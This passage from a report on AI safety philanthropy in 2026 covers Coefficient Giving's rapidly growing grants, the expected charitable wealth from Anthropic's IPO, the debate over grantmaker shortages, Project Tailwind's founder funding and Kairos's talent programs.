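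Berger gave a more general reply in July 2026, saying that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role" (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Even if he is right about its share of the money, a small group of advisers who read the same arguments and trust the same experts could still lead several funders to the same mistake.

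### The expected wave of AI wealth

Opening to other donors could quickly become more important, because many new donors may come from AI companies. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American giving.

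The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donating 10 per cent of that each year would come to $37 billion. Both the asset estimate and the payout rate could be wrong. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that AI donors will eventually pay out at rates nearer the bottom of the expected range, as earlier donors did. At 5 per cent, the annual total would be $18.5 billion.

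Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after the largest share offering in history, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. OpenAI has postponed its listing and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion after weak interest from investors.

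Anthropic's listing alone creates large charitable sums on paper. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The seven founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. Spending a tenth of the combined total each year would mean roughly $26 billion a year.

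Very little of this money can move yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic has not set a timetable for its charitable fund. The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the share offering's documents. Donor-advised funds, which let employees put money in now and recommend gifts later, have no annual payout requirement.

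Nobody knows how much money will go to AI safety, let alone to training people for it. Asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea". EA Funds expects the shortage to shift from funding to organisations that can use it. It thinks the field already has many fellowships and courses that train people but much less that helps them start something new. If that is right, another large sum for existing training programs would do less good than helping their graduates found organisations.

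The new money would also tie AI safety more closely to the companies it studies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Adding donors from Anthropic would reduce the field's reliance on Good Ventures, but the two sources of wealth overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore shrink both the new donors' giving and some of the money Good Ventures' founders have set aside for charity.

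## What is funded for AI safety talent in 2026

In 2026 Coefficient Giving kept funding the courses, student groups and career changes that the old program had supported, and it gave at least one of the organisations behind them far more money than before. Its AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple this year, but the published figures don't show capacity building's share. In September it began publicly searching for people who could found new organisations.

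### Routes open to applicants

In its spring 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving described the capacity building team's job much as it had before. It credited the team's earlier grants with much of what its catastrophic risk work has achieved so far, but gave no figures.

Most of the old program's routes still exist:

- Anyone with a training program, event, group or media project about transformative AI can apply at any time under Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*.
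- Programs and events on other catastrophic risks or on effective altruism have their own call, which also takes applications all year, according to the listing *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*.
- People changing careers can get money for graduate study, an unpaid internship or a few months of independent study. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to applicants in any country and now includes what used to be a separate biosecurity scholarship.
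- Organisers of AI safety student groups apply to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for the field. In July 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, handed this funding over to Kairos. Effective altruism groups go to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead.

In its autumn 2026 updates, Coefficient Giving still listed fellowships, scholarships, support for group organisers and career funding among its opportunities. The same updates mention about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. That money came from a separate call by the Effective Giving and Careers Fund, so it doesn't count towards the capacity building team's grants.

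Until 25 January 2026, people could apply to Coefficient Giving's AI governance team for money for research, fellowships and courses. According to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving closed the call to give staff more time to look for gaps themselves. Someone planning an AI policy fellowship can still apply through the capacity building call, which covers governance.

Applicants to that call may wait longer because Coefficient Giving now allows three months for most decisions, up from eight weeks. For career grants it aims for six weeks, and in May 2026 it brought in BlueDot Impact, itself a grantee, to spend several weeks helping evaluate applications. Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions.

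A delay matters more to someone between jobs than to an established organisation. Bryce Cai, a former startup founder, used a career grant to move into testing what AI systems can do in biology. He estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose his story for its website, so it is a best-case example.

### How much money there is

The totals come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post that Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, published in September 2026.

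| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

These are commitments, and many of them cover several years, so longer grants could inflate a yearly total without paying for any more work. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it received over the previous four. That increase comes mainly from higher annual funding, which has risen by a factor of at least two and a half.

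The AI total includes an unspecified amount for capacity building. The technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter, and the governance team moved over $140 million. Oehlsen doesn't say whether her total includes governance. The remainder is less than $54 million if it does and $194 million if it doesn't. Either figure is an upper limit on the capacity building in the total, because the remainder also covers other work. The total may not include the capacity building team's grants for work across several risks, and the Opportunities Fund publishes only a cumulative figure.

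Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant and thanked the capacity building team for it. This grant gives a firmer minimum for 2026 funding and equals about a tenth of everything the old program had given away by mid-2025.

The rise in the total is still weak evidence that training received more money, because a few very large research grants account for much of it. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research. That grant is nearly as large as the whole AI total for 2024. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was a month old when it announced the money in July. The grant pays for direct work, but it also creates jobs for people leaving the training programs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites theorists, engineers and operations staff to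 apply.

At the start of the year, Coefficient Giving did not expect such a rise. In the March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". Grantmakers, he wrote, had to divide their time between expanding existing grantees and creating new organisations, which take a lot of work before they can absorb much money. Some teams would therefore be preparing for growth in 2027 and 2028. By May, Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion to AI and biosecurity together, and by September it expected to give more than that to AI alone. The warning proved too cautious partly because Resolution could take $160 million almost as soon as it existed.

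### Faster decisions and active grantmaking

The technical safety team tried a quicker approval process first, for a 2025 call for research proposals that helped the team make more than 200 grants that year. In spring 2026, George Rosenfeld, the deputy director, and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking across the division. Grantmakers now spend less time investigating each proposal, and only one other person has to actively approve a typical grant. The division also dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough.

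Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million 12 days after his first conversation with Coefficient Giving. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant funds capacity building, regardless of which team recommended it.

Grants have also become larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Its staff now encourage strong grantees to ask for more, including for computing power and higher salaries. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. A big grant to a familiar organisation takes far less staff time per dollar than hundreds of small ones, but a mistake wastes more money, and fewer people now check for mistakes.

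Oehlsen accepts this partly because she thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. She also expects new donors to enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well. On this view, a dollar is worth more to a grantee today than in two years. The second reason holds even if AI progress slows, provided the donors arrive.

By contrast, active grantmaking takes a lot of staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's governance team, writes that the organisation funds proposals it receives, renews and expands past grants, and creates new grantees by finding founders for projects it thinks are missing. His examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. His colleagues shifted toward creating new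 grantees because these missing projects had not attracted good applications.

It is hard to tell from outside whether this approach works well enough to justify the effort. Muehlhauser reports strong success, and Berger writes that many of the best grants existed only because staff had recruited a founder. Aaron Scher replied to Muehlhauser that building a field is usually very hard and that he had seen no evidence to justify confidence in this approach. Neither Muehlhauser nor Berger says how many attempts failed, which Scher would need to know to judge it.

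### The dispute over grantmakers

Muehlhauser wrote his post to recruit staff. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that hiring one fewer person usually means the money goes unspent for another year.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't see why the money had to go unspent. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund's temporary grantmakers give away millions after a month or two of investigation. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, though perhaps not at the level he had in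 mind.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider mix of donors, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for cost-effectiveness.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
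- It is waiting in the queue.

Having more grantmakers would not help with the first two. The other two come from a shortage of staff time, but a funder can also save time by investigating grants less rigorously. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do that. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, answered that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

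Later events support Buhl's view. Applications for the new jobs closed on 24 May, so few of the people hired can have contributed much to the $352 million committed in August. Mostly the same staff committed about as much in one month as they had in the previous year, with shorter investigations and larger grants. Procedure had probably limited grantmaking at least as much as headcount had. Coefficient Giving may still need more grantmakers, because finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet can't be shortened in the same way.

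Marcus Abramovitch based his objection on an estimate that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 on funding it. That made 28 for each grantmaker, which didn't seem to him like many to handle. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the people who matter are those who could be working in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He wrote that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

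Coefficient Giving wanted to hire more than ten people across five teams and extended its deadline by a week because too few had applied. It later told many rejected candidates by email that it had received over 1,500 applications, according to one who quoted the email in the discussion. Some commenters took this as proof that the shortage was imaginary.

But 1,500 applications show only that many people want the work. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving won't hire below its bar, and that it can take on only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers. By his account, people who can lead others are scarce. He also named four colleagues his team hired during or soon after university who went on to direct large sums of money. Coefficient Giving is trying to train some grantmakers itself. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a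 placement in which fellows help investigate grants and plan new organisations.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, in September 2026. Oehlsen thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting something of their own. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* calls talent "the bottleneck to progress". It also describes a network of talent scouts, a reward for referring successful founders, and workshops and pitch days with partner organisations.

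Candidates first submit their details, and promising ones then send a proposal and attend a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving aims to decide soon afterwards. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, there are three sizes of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
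| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Start something large with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organisation |

Founders can apply for the next stage whenever they are ready. They can also propose a new team at an existing organisation, or a public-benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer everyone, and its automated systems filter out submissions they flag as AI-generated. The call was still open as of the autumn updates.

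Part of Tailwind is capacity building, though it isn't labelled that way. Scouts, referral rewards and pre-seed grants all increase the number of people able to lead AI safety work. Most of the larger grants, however, would pay for the work itself. If a founder gets $15 million for a new auditing organisation, most of it will go on auditing. Counting all of Tailwind's money as capacity building would therefore overstate the total.

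Tailwind is also aimed at different people from the older schemes. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders with deep research experience, strong technical ability or a record of building companies, and few students have any of these. The routes for students and career changers remain open, however, which suggests that Coefficient Giving is not shifting away from newcomers. Kairos is even better evidence of this, because it works mainly with people early in their careers.

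### Kairos

Kairos began in mid-2024 by supporting university groups through a program now called Pathfinder. It then took over SPAR, in which people new to AI safety do research under a mentor. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* lists an $886,285 grant from Open Philanthropy to Kairos in October 2024, and the new grant is 56 times as large.

Coefficient Giving funds Kairos. Kairos thanks the capacity building team, and Asya Bergal in particular, for backing it and "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Kairos doesn't name the fund or the donor, but its work is mostly about AI, which suggests the money came through the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The donor was probably Good Ventures.

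Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. SPAR is five times as large as when Kairos took it over and expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round, from 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos has also taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops and now runs a residency for generalists, people who can manage projects, events and organisations. In April 2026 it argued that the field was shorter of such people than of researchers.

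Kairos counts around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case. Kairos credits its programs with a large part of this result, citing surveys before and after each program and the fact that many of these people had been through no others. SPAR rejected several thousand applicants in a single round, so it is better placed than almost any other program to make the comparison Thomas-Walters proposed.

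Kairos's most important finding, if it holds up, is that its best participants now take an estimated five to nine months to start making a difference. In 2024 it estimated one to three years, and worried that this was too slow if transformative AI came soon. The shorter time would weaken the main argument for favouring experienced founders over students. But the new estimate covers only the most promising people, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30 per cent in Pathfinder. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If those moves don't work out, most of the loss falls on the participants.

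Kairos also plans to open an incubator in early 2027 for people founding new organisations, mainly non-technical ones. It is testing a shared database of program participants and job applicants, so that organisations can pass on the names of promising people. Candidates can see their own profiles and opt out. The database might eventually help Kairos and others measure what their programs achieve.

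Kairos is doing all this with a very new staff. It had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant, and it wants 18 by the end of the year. Its funding is secure for two years, but renewal may depend on how AI companies fare, because the field's donors have so much wealth tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the companies' valuations or revenues are to fall by about 80 per cent within two years. One person Chen consulted cited an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher.
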